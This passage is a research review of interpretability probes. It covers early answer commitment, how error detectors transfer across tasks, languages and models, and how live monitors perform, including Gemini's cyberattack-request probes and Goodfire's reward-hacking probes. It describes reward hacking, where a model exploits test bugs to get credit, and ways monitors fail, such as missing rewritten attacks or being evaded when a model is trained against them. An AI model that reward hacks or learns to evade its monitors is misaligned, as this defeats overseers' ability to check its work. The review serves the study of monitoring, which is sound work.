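The car-wash result suggests that a model that has an answer early isn't necessarily committed to it. A student might guess that 36 + 59 is 95 and then add the numbers to make sure. The answer never changes, but the check is real because the student would have changed the answer if the sum had come out differently. If a model's answer stays the same throughout its written reasoning, we therefore can't tell from that alone whether the reasoning was a real check or text that couldn't have changed the answer.

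Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, took 90 points at which a small version of DeepSeek-R1 already had the right answer to a maths problem. At each point, they inserted a false statement that the model had made an error and that the answer was a different number. Only 32.2% of answers were right when they forced the model to answer immediately, but 93.6% were right when they let it continue reasoning, almost the same as without the false correction (94.4%).

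The later reasoning clearly helped here, although it would have looked unnecessary if nothing had gone wrong. The result comes from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so it doesn't show that R1's repeated review of the "New World Order" options was a real check. Inserting the same kind of false correction into R1's reasoning on easy questions would help determine whether it was.

Zhou and colleagues also show why a prediction of the final answer can't tell a user when to stop the model:

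gain from stopping = chance that the current answer is right − chance that the final answer will be right

Suppose two responses each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but the first's current answer has a 75% chance of being right and the second's has a 25% chance. Stopping would help the first and hurt the second. In practice, the model rarely lost a correct answer. The researchers restarted the reasoning four times from each of 379 points where the model had the right answer, and at 348 of them it kept that answer every time.

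### Whether the test creates the commitment

A model forced to give an answer may choose one only because it was asked. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report as evidence of an earlier choice. In one experiment, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B had to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". When Shkolnikov later asked what they had chosen, their answers were spread across the ten options.

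Every run had the same text up to that question and therefore the same internal state, so the runs couldn't have contained different secret choices. The differences arose only when the models answered. When the prompt assigned a secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9% probability. They could retain a choice, but they hadn't made one when instructed to.

This objection is weaker when forced answers at many points all match the eventual answer, because the model's state must at least have strongly favoured that answer. Probes provide better evidence because they read the state without adding text. Boppana and colleagues' probes and forced answers both predicted R1's MMLU answers early, so the added text can't explain the whole result.

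But a probe can predict an answer without detecting a decision. Cox and colleagues think their probes detect general concepts such as "implausible", which make the answer predictable in context. If a model always picks its most probable next token, the prompt alone determines its answer, even if the model needs pages of calculation to reach it. Commitment therefore has to mean that the answer is already present in a form that a simple method can read.

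The tools can also distort what they measure. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of R1, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning, but the probes did not. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the model may have relied too heavily on whatever it was working on when it was interrupted. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that forcing an answer may make a model settle on something it would otherwise have continued to consider.

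Jo found that the activation oracle's accuracy depended heavily on how its question was worded. Even when given internal states from tokens that already contained the recommendation, the oracle identified it correctly in two of 16 cases when asked what answer the model would give, and in 11 when asked whether the model would say "walk or drive". The oracle's failure to find an early answer is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

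### Training models to stop pretending

Parekh and Goyal used forced answers to train models to write less after settling on an answer. They marked every step after the first correct forced answer as unnecessary and trained a probe to recognise such steps. During reinforcement learning, a correct response received no reward if the probe rated too much of its reasoning as unnecessary.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the share of responses that the probe flagged fell from 27% to 8%. Penalising length instead made the reasoning shorter but raised the share to 37%. Because the training had used the same probe, Parekh and Goyal also had GPT-4.1 judge the reasoning without seeing the probe's scores. It rated 73% of responses as faithful, up from 49%.

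Their labels can mistake a lucky guess for commitment, because they require only one correct forced answer and not a stable one. With four options, ten independent guesses would include at least one correct answer 94% of the time:

1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 0.94

Forced answers from the same response aren't independent, so the real risk is lower. It is also much lower for programming problems than for multiple-choice questions. Removing text after a lucky guess could still remove reasoning that the model needed. At the end of training, the model solved 18.3% of the programming problems, while a model trained without the probe solved 21.4%. The difference is about four problems out of 131, which is too small to show whether the training removed useful reasoning.

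## Whether the signals carry over to other tasks and models

A detector is most useful where nobody has marked the answers, so it has to work on cases that differ from its training examples. Suppose researchers train one on English questions about people's birthplaces, which Llama 3.1 8B answers without any documents. A new test can differ from that training set in several ways.

| What changes | Example |
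|---|---|
| The questions | Birthplaces of other people |
| The wording | The same questions with typos or an unusual word order |
| The task | Sums instead of birthplaces |
| The source of the answer | The same questions with an encyclopedia article in the prompt |
| The language | The same questions in Arabic |
| The model | The same questions answered by a Qwen model |

Success on new questions of the same type is weak evidence that a detector will work on other tasks or models, because the detector can rely on anything that correlates with errors in its training set. In Cheang and colleagues' data, a person's fame predicted many of the errors. A detector that measured only fame would do well on new questions about birthplaces, but it would be no use on a sum like 47 + 38, which doesn't involve a person.

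A low score on a new task can also mean that the task is hard for any detector. A fairer measure compares two detectors on the same task:

loss from transfer = AUROC of a detector trained on the new task − AUROC of the transferred detector

### Probes on a model's own answers

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained linear probes to predict whether versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. The models could answer at any length, and the probes worked best on the words that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For the chat version of Mistral, probing these words instead of the end of the response raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.92 on maths. Llama's chat version improved less on trivia, from 0.81 to 0.83.

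The best position was similar across ten datasets, but the probes themselves mostly didn't transfer. They usually beat chance on a new dataset, but rarely did better than the lowest logit among the answer's tokens, which needs no training. The test was also generous. The researchers chose the layer and position that worked best on the new dataset, and they counted reversed signals as successes:

score = the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC

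A probe with an AUROC of 0.3 would score 0.7 with its predictions reversed, but a user without answers marked right or wrong wouldn't know to reverse them. Weak transfer under these conditions is strong evidence that these probes are not general error detectors.

Probes transferred better between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two tests of common sense. In one exception that Orgad and colleagues couldn't explain, transfer from trivia to maths differed from transfer in the other direction. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) found the same grouping in three other small models, where probes transferred between sets of general-knowledge questions but not between these and maths or biology.

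More recent tests also found that transfer between tasks is usually weak. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested neurons whose activity predicts false answers, and the average AUROC across five models fell from 0.783 within a subject area to 0.563 across areas. CRV's circuit fingerprints also mostly failed on new tasks. Transfer tends to succeed between similar tasks. Boppana and colleagues' probes transferred from one multiple-choice test to another, and Villuri and colleagues' probes worked on unseen logical structures.

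The angle between probe directions, which researchers often use to explain these failures, only partly explains them. In *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), the directions for school science, biology and common misconceptions were close to perpendicular in five models, with most cosine similarities below 0.17. But in Azizian and colleagues' data, the angle explained only 35% of the variation in transfer. The angle is also the same whichever of two tasks a probe is trained on, while transfer often differs. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a probe for a model's verdict on its own answers scored 0.934 when moved from a sentence-logic task to trivia, but 0.587 when moved from trivia to sentence logic.

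### Whether there is a shared truth direction

Other researchers train probes on true and false statements that they supply, not on the model's own answers. Some of them argue that a model represents truth in the same way for many subjects. An early difficulty was that probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". As described by Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Bürger and colleagues (2024) proposed that two directions explain this. In simplified form:

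state = average state + t · G + t · s · P

Here *t* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *s* is 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. *G* is a general truth direction, while *P* reverses under negation. A probe that sees only ordinary statements can't separate the two, so it learns *G* + *P*. If they are perpendicular, the gap between its scores for true and false statements is proportional to:

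- |G|² + |P|² for ordinary statements
- |G|² − |P|² for negated statements

The probe therefore gets negated statements backwards wherever *P* is larger than *G*. Poulis and colleagues found this in Llama 3.1 8B, where probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked negated statements almost perfectly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. The two directions were about equally strong at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied. *G* dominated in the middle layers, where the probes worked on both affirmative and negated statements. Whether truth directions appear universal may therefore depend on the layer studied.

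Liu, Chen and colleagues tried to find a direction shared across tasks by training on more varied data (*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, 2024). A probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was 82% accurate on that set but only 54% on eight others, where guessing would give about 50%. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy to about 70% on kinds of task absent from the training data. The variety of the datasets mattered more than the amount of data, since about ten examples from each were enough.

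However, many of the false answers were not the model's own mistakes, because the researchers picked them at random from wrong options or had GPT-4 write them. The probe may therefore partly detect implausible text. When Azizian and colleagues used the model's own answers and trained on every task but one, performance on the remaining task still dropped substantially. They had only six training tasks, so the difference in results could come from the number of tasks or from the source of the errors.

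*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that general and specific truth directions exist side by side. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but scored close to chance, at about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. A single probe trained on all these cases worked on each of them.

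That success doesn't require a shared direction, because a probe can add up separate ones:

(v₁ + v₂) · h = v₁ · h + v₂ · h

If two probes are trained on different tasks and each one's output barely changes on the other's task, their sum works on both tasks but may still fail on a third. Azizian and colleagues found that adding separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the tasks. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be sums of specific ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, pushing along most of the specific directions slightly strengthened the model's preference for correct answers, while pushing along the general direction weakened it. Success after joint training is therefore good evidence that one detector can cover several known tasks, but only testing on a task left out of training can show that the detector is general.

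### From arithmetic to facts

Poulis and colleagues ran the most direct test of transfer from arithmetic to facts. They trained probes to separate correct equations, such as 37 + 15 = 52, from incorrect ones, then applied them to statements about which country a city is in. At layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe trained on one-step equations reached an average AUROC of 0.96, while a probe trained on two-step equations transferred poorly. When the prompt asked whether the statement was correct, the two-step probe's AUROC rose to 0.96 and the one-step probe's rose to 1.00.

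These scores show that the model represents the correctness of simple sums and simple facts in a similar way, at least when it judges statements written by someone else. They are weaker evidence of a signal that the model's answers don't reveal, because the study didn't compare the probes with those answers. The logit margin might have worked just as well.

Probes also transferred poorly to harder tasks within a single subject. A probe trained to count how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. Missing information can't explain the gap of 0.25, because the second probe detected that information.

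*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* also tested its probes for useful reasoning states on 600 combinations of training and test task in each of two models. On new tasks, the probes beat their controls by an average of 0.145 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.123 in Qwen2.5 7B, about half their advantage on the tasks they were trained on. In Llama, probes transferred better between arithmetic tasks than between arithmetic and any other type of task.

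These probes all predict whether something is correct or will lead to a correct answer. None of the studies trained a detector to distinguish computed, recalled and improvised answers and then tested whether it carried over between arithmetic and factual recall.

### New wording and new languages

A probe can fail on altered statements because it learned the wrong pattern, or because the model no longer clearly represents whether they are true. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, separated these possibilities by training new probes on the altered statements. Their alterations included adding typos and stray punctuation, changing the word order, negating the statements, and translating them into French and Spanish.

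For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC on the original statements was between 0.75 and 0.98, depending on the dataset. It fell as the text became less probable under the model, even though each probe had trained on the altered text. The decline was about as steep for questions that the model had answered correctly. Negated statements were an exception. New probes with several layers classified them as well as ordinary statements, so the earlier failures came from the probes and not from the model's states.

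Translation weakened the internal signals more than its effect on the model's predictions would suggest. Some of this could come from translation errors, which can make a true statement false. *CrossHallu* (2026), which compares English with Arabic, notes that researchers have tested most internal detectors only in English.

Arithmetic may be less sensitive to wording. Naganna and colleagues trained separate probes on problems written in symbols, words and code, and the probes first exceeded 50% accuracy at the same layer for all three formats. This suggests that each Llama model reaches the result at a similar depth regardless of format, but it doesn't show whether a probe trained on one format works on another.

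### With and without a supplied document

Many chatbots search for documents before they answer. A model can then copy an answer from the text, so a detector that learned to recognise missing knowledge may give the wrong warning. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, studied both settings with a detector called BEATRICE. It uses four kinds of signal from a single forward pass:

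- the hidden state, meaning the residual stream at one middle layer
- token probabilities, including the entropy and the margin between the two likeliest tokens
- the size of each layer's attention and MLP outputs, and how far each one raises or lowers the logit of the token written
- the amount and concentration of attention between the document, the question and the answer

Small neural networks combine these signals in all 15 possible ways, and a selection procedure keeps the few combinations that work best together. The researchers trained BEATRICE on answers from Qwen3.5-9B to questions that require several facts, then tested it on three sets of simpler questions that were not in its training data. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

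| Questions | Without a document | With a document |
|---|---|---|
| Same datasets as in training | 0.839 | 0.932 |
| PopQA (unseen) | 0.924 | 0.948 |
| Natural Questions (unseen) | 0.814 | 0.896 |
| TriviaQA (unseen) | 0.874 | 0.930 |

This is good transfer, but all six datasets contain factual questions with short answers. BEATRICE also worked when a real search system supplied the documents, with an AUROC of 0.891 compared with 0.852 for the best alternative.

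To see which signals mattered, the researchers replaced one kind at a time with its average value. They counted how many of the detector's decisions changed, and in what share of those cases the original decision had been right. If a signal made no difference to accuracy, that share would be 50%.

| Signal replaced | Changed, no document | Original right | Changed, with document | Original right |
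|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 39% | 60% | 67% | 96% |
| Token probabilities | 4% | 75% | 3% | 58% |
| Layer outputs | 12% | 56% | 7% | 90% |
| Attention | 3% | 57% | 7% | 81% |

Token probabilities were the most reliable of the three weaker signals without a document and the least reliable with one. The hidden state seems to be the strongest signal, but this partly reflects how the detector had learned to use it. A version built without hidden states still scored 0.832 without a document and 0.910 with one on the familiar datasets, though its score fell further on two of the unseen datasets.

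The attention signal responds to whether the answer appears word for word in the document, which helps when the document is good. But on Natural Questions, adding a document lowered Qwen's accuracy from 43% to 33%, and 45% of the wrong answers appeared in the document. Whenever attention changed the decision about one of these copied errors, the new decision was wrong.

Liu, Tang and Tung trained a separate detector for each setting and did not report how well either one works unchanged in the other. The closest evidence comes from networks that measured the model's state before it saw the document. Combinations of only these networks were the worst at judging the answers the model gave after seeing it. For Qwen, each of the ten best combinations included exactly one such network, but for Gemma 4, nine of the ten best included none. Measuring the model's state before it sees a document may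 therefore help, but it is a poor substitute for measuring it afterwards.

### New models

Researchers can't simply move a probe from one model to another, because its weights refer to particular positions in one model's list of activations, and another model's list may have a different length and arrangement. The method can still transfer. After retraining on Gemma 4, BEATRICE scored between 0.853 and 0.972. Some of the wrong answers may have been easy to detect, because the labels count refusals as wrong and Gemma often refused. In contrast, semantic entropy fell below chance on several datasets because Gemma repeated the same refusal or the same wrong answer.

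The same method can also produce a probe that works on new datasets for one model but not for another. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, correctness probes for a Llama model beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label by 18.9 percentage points on their own dataset and 15.2 points on others. Probes for Gemma and Qwen models did worse than this baseline, on average, on new datasets.

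Another approach is to have a second model read the answer and to probe the second model instead of the one that wrote it. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) found that probes on Llama 2 models could detect unsupported statements written by a different model. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses this approach to check answers against documents. On a new dataset, its probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries, even though their training data included summaries.

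A model that reads another model's answer can detect that the answer is false or unsupported. But it didn't produce the answer, so its activations contain no direct trace of whether the original model computed, recalled or improvised it.

### Why transfer is weak

Detectors may fail to transfer because models go wrong in different ways. Dropping a carry in arithmetic has little in common with inventing a birthplace, and errors can differ even within one dataset. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to predict the pattern of answers. The probes identified questions that produced more than ten different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model kept giving the same wrong answer. To test this explanation, researchers could train a detector on invented birthplaces, then test it on invented film directors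 and on birthplaces the model got wrong through a false association. If it did better on the film directors, the way the error arose would matter more than the subject.

Detectors may also learn quirks of their datasets. *PARALLAX* (2026) describes surface artefacts as pervasive in popular collections of model errors. Liu, Tang and Tung trained a language model to predict errors from the text alone. With documents, it scored 0.90 on the familiar datasets but only 0.62 on Natural Questions and 0.64 on TriviaQA. BEATRICE scored 0.90 and 0.93 on those two. Quirks can therefore produce a high score that doesn't transfer, though they explain less of BEATRICE's performance. The case that probes rely on quirks would be stronger if matching right and wrong answers for length, format and subject lowered a probe's score on its own dataset but not on others.

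If the only problem is narrow training data, adding new kinds of task should improve results on tasks left out of training, while adding more examples of the old kinds should not. Liu and colleagues found roughly this pattern, and it is the best evidence that some of the weakness can be fixed. But their probe was still only 70% accurate. If accuracy on left-out tasks kept rising with the variety of training tasks until it matched that of detectors trained directly on them, narrow data would be enough to explain the weakness. If it levelled off well below that, even after researchers had removed the quirks, different mechanisms would be the more likely cause.

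## Monitoring answers as they are generated

A high AUROC on a benchmark doesn't show that a detector would work in a live chatbot. In a study, researchers can sample every answer ten times and set the threshold after seeing the scores, but a live monitor has to flag an answer before the user sees it, using a threshold set in advance. The monitor also has to run on every answer. Attribution graphs take far too much computation for that, and repeated sampling is hard to sustain. The threshold also has to keep working after a model update or when users start asking about other subjects.

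Probes are the fastest option and use the least compute. A linear probe uses activations the model has already computed, so it adds almost no work. For Llama 3.3 70B, it needs 8,192 multiplications per token, compared with roughly 70 billion for the model itself. Probes can also be used to intervene while a model is still writing. Boppana and colleagues, for example, used one to end a model's reasoning early.

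### Invented details in long answers

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag made-up names, dates and citations as a model writes them. They chose these details because each has a clear beginning and end, so a probe can judge it as soon as it appears. Checking whole claims means waiting for the sentence to finish, and one sentence can contain tens of claims that each need several web searches.

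To collect examples, the researchers asked five open models for as many specific details as possible about research topics, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the details, searched the web and labelled each one. They counted a detail as invented if Claude found it unsupported or couldn't verify it, so a true but obscure detail could be counted as invented.

Claude's labels contain many errors. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. The researchers also planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, and Claude caught 81% of them but wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Some of the probes' apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes in the labels.

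The simpler version of the detector is a linear probe that gives every token a score between 0 and 1. Each detail gets the score of its highest-scoring token, because in a phrase such as "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. A second version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to the model's layers. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. The training data contained no medical or maths questions from these tests.

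| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maths solutions | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

In long answers, semantic entropy also required far more computation, because it needed ten sampled continuations for every detail. Asking the models whether their own sentences contained invented details worked poorly, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. The trivia scores are higher than they would be on unfiltered questions, because the test included only questions that a model got right all five times or wrong all five times.

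At a threshold that flagged 10% of the supported details in long factual answers, the LoRA probe caught 72% of the invented ones, the linear probe 65% and semantic entropy 39%. A false alarm rate of 10% is high for a long answer. If an answer contains 20 correct details and the false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

A probe can assess a detail only once the model has written it, so a chatbot that shows text immediately would show the user an invented detail before flagging it. Holding back the latest few words would mostly solve this, because half of the details in Llama 3.1 8B's answers were at most 5 tokens long and 90% were at most 13.

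The adapters can harm the model they monitor. Without a safeguard, they lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 71% to 63%, and the adapted model's answers won only 36% of comparisons with the original model's. Adding a penalty for changing the model's output probabilities removed both losses and kept the AUROC at 0.89.

### What these probes respond to

Maths solutions contain no invented names or citations to check, so the researchers used the probe's highest score in each solution to predict whether the final answer was wrong. Longer solutions give a probe more chances to produce a high score, and models probably write longer solutions to harder problems. But length is unlikely to explain the whole result, because taking the highest token entropy in each solution reached only 0.69 on Llama 3.3 70B. The probes seem to detect some more general sign of error. Their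 advantage wasn't consistent, since on Llama 3.1 8B semantic entropy scored 0.852 on maths and the linear probe 0.845.

This general sign may have little to do with improvisation. When a LoRA probe on one model was applied to another model's answers, its AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its score on its own model's answers. The probed model hadn't written those answers, so most of the signal must come from the text and from what the probed model has learned about the subject. Larger models made better detectors, which fits this explanation, but their adapters were also larger.

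These labels, like those used for CRV and HaluNet, mark whether a detail is true, not how the model produced it. The probes may also miss false claims that combine real things, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", where the academy exists even if the election never happened.

### Long inputs and unfamiliar requests

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind prepared probes for a real product. The probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks. The results are useful evidence about the cost of running probes and the effects of changing inputs, and they informed probes that now run in Gemini. They aren't evidence that a probe can catch improvised answers, because the probes tested read only the user's prompt.

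Checking every conversation with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of the service. The researchers put the cost of their probes at less than a ten-thousandth of that of a language-model monitor. They chose each threshold on separate validation data by minimising a weighted error:

weighted error = sum of (weight × error rate) / sum of weights

The researchers gave a weight of 50 to wrongly flagging an ordinary request, 5 to missing an attack, and 2 to wrongly flagging a harmless question about cybersecurity. Attacks are rare, and the researchers wanted almost no false alarms in ordinary use. An operator looking for improvised answers would also have to choose weights, and the right ones would depend on what the system does after an alarm.

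Long prompts caused the biggest failures. An attention probe trained on short prompts missed 10% of attacks in other short prompts but 88% of attacks in prompts that also contained a lot of code. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks in these long prompts, because a few suspicious tokens barely change the average of a long text. Using the highest-scoring tokens avoids this problem but gives harmless text more chances to trigger an alarm. One such probe caught every attack in the long prompts but wrongly flagged 82% of the harmless ones.

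The researchers selected a design that takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of harmless ones, although it was trained only on short prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but required 22 times the resources of training on short ones.

The selected probe was still vulnerable to changes in wording, missing 9% of ordinary short attacks but 42% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. A monitor for improvised answers would face less deliberate evasion, since someone asking for a birthplace, for example, has no reason to disguise the question. But it would still encounter unfamiliar subjects and writing styles, and detectors often transfer poorly to these.

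Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model. They used the probe's result in clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than either method alone and cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything. The margins of error overlapped, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving.

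### Monitors for reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting credit for a task by a shortcut, such as exploiting a bug in the test, instead of doing the task as intended. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a direction in a model's internal activations that accompanies this behaviour. The researchers found it by comparing average activations on simple, artificial code examples. Goodfire reports that probes for the behaviour work well beyond their training data and catch cases missed by a language model reading the written reasoning. The probes also need little enough computation to run in real time, so an operator could pause a task while the model is still cheating.

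This is encouraging evidence for live monitoring, but most reward hacking doesn't involve improvised answers. In one form that Goodfire counts, the model does recall an answer instead of computing it, by copying a memorised solution. A probe for reward hacking in general wouldn't distinguish this form from the others.

The direction also responds strongly to ordinary web text about cheating, including a passage about computers designed to be fast only during speed tests. That supports Goodfire's interpretation, but it also suggests that a model might set off a false alarm just by discussing cheating.

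There is no known public account of a deployed monitor for improvised answers, although companies may run monitors they haven't described. Obeso and colleagues consider their probes too unreliable for production use.

### How many alarms are right

How far an operator can trust an alarm depends heavily on how often the model improvises. Let *b* be the share of answers that are improvised, *r* the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* its false positive rate. Then:

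share of alarms that are right = b · r / (b · r + (1 − b) · f)

Suppose 2% of answers are improvised and a monitor catches 80% of them with a false positive rate of 5%. Out of 10,000 answers, it would flag 160 of the 200 improvised ones and 490 of the other 9,800, so only 160 of its 650 alarms (25%) would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to 1.6% with the monitor still catching 80% of improvised answers. With the LoRA probe's figures for long factual answers, 72% caught and a 10% false positive rate, only 13% of alarms would be correct.

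Some models guess much more often on hard questions. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. The firm's test of factual knowledge, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the rate as:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The 59% therefore applies only to questions that Astra didn't answer correctly. If Astra answers 70% of the questions correctly, it would give wrong answers to 59% of the remaining 30%, or about 18% of all questions. The 70% is an assumption, but a plausible one, because Claude Fable 5.1 scored 68% and Artificial Analysis ranks Astra second only to the newer Fable 5.2.

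Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4%. With the same assumed accuracy, it would answer 1.2% of all questions incorrectly. The table shows what the same monitor would do in each case, assuming all of these wrong answers are improvised.

| Improvised answers | Caught, per 10,000 | False alarms, per 10,000 | Alarms that are right | Improvised share of unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% (Argon's rate) | 96 | 494 | 16% | 0.3% |
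| 2% | 160 | 490 | 25% | 0.4% |
| 18% (Astra's rate) | 1,440 | 410 | 78% | 4.4% |

An alarm is much more trustworthy for the model that guesses often, but the absence of an alarm is less reassuring. A company that replaced one model with the other would therefore have to reconsider how much to trust an alarm, even if the monitor's catch rate and false positive rate stayed the same. Those rates would probably change too, since a probe has to be retrained for each new model.

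These figures don't measure improvisation in ordinary use. The firm has removed questions that had become too easy, so everyday questions should produce fewer wrong answers. The rate also includes false facts the model recalled and leaves out lucky guesses.

### What to do after an alarm

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that in models with more than 410 million parameters, a model's output confidence detected errors at least as well as probes did. On this account, probes are mainly useful for warnings before the model has written anything, when the system can still search for a document and add it to the prompt. Obeso and colleagues' results suggest that probes also help with long answers. *Detection Without Correction* also reports that attempts to correct errors by steering the model's internal activity failed in all seven models.

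The simplest response to a high monitor score is to abstain. Obeso and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.3 70B on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They stopped the model and declined to answer whenever the monitor scored a token above 0.5. Without the monitor, the model answered 76% of the questions and got 28% of those right. With it, the model answered 19% and got 50% right. Per 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from 549 to 95, but right answers also fell from 212 to 96.

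That tradeoff may be worthwhile for questions about medical doses but not for trivia, and it gets worse as improvised answers become rarer. In the 2% example, abstaining would prevent 160 improvised answers but withhold 490 others, many of them probably correct.

Looking up the answer is better when the question asks for a fact. A false alarm may delay the user only a little, and the system would search for 650 answers instead of all 10,000. Gemini similarly uses a probe that takes little compute to decide when to run a check that takes much more. But a search for Brenda Johnston could find the wrong person, and documents can also mislead a model about questions it would otherwise get right, as happened with Qwen on Natural Questions.

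For a calculation such as cos(23423), the obvious response is to call a calculator. The result will be exact to many digits, but only for the expression the model enters. A calculator set to degrees gives 0.921 instead of 0.755. When Llama multiplied 7 by 14 too early in a longer expression, checking that step with a calculator would have returned 98 and left the mistake in place. The system would have to send the whole original expression, not just the suspicious step.

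The model can also recompute the answer in writing. It might work out 412 × 389 as 412 × 400 − 412 × 11, which is 164,800 − 4,532 = 160,268. This puts the intermediate results in the text, where later steps can use them and a program can check them. Asking for another attempt without written steps is less promising, since it fixed few of the wrong additions that Sun and colleagues' probes had flagged. Retrying a factual question may repeat a confident false association.

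The question usually shows whether the system needs a search or a calculator, so the monitor only has to determine when the extra check is worth running, not how the model produced its answer.

In a long answer, the system can replace or withdraw one detail and keep the rest. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes to find invented details during generation and other probes to grade the model's corrections and retractions. Developers can use such grades as rewards in training. However, training against a monitor can make the monitor less reliable, because the model may learn to avoid detection without making fewer errors.
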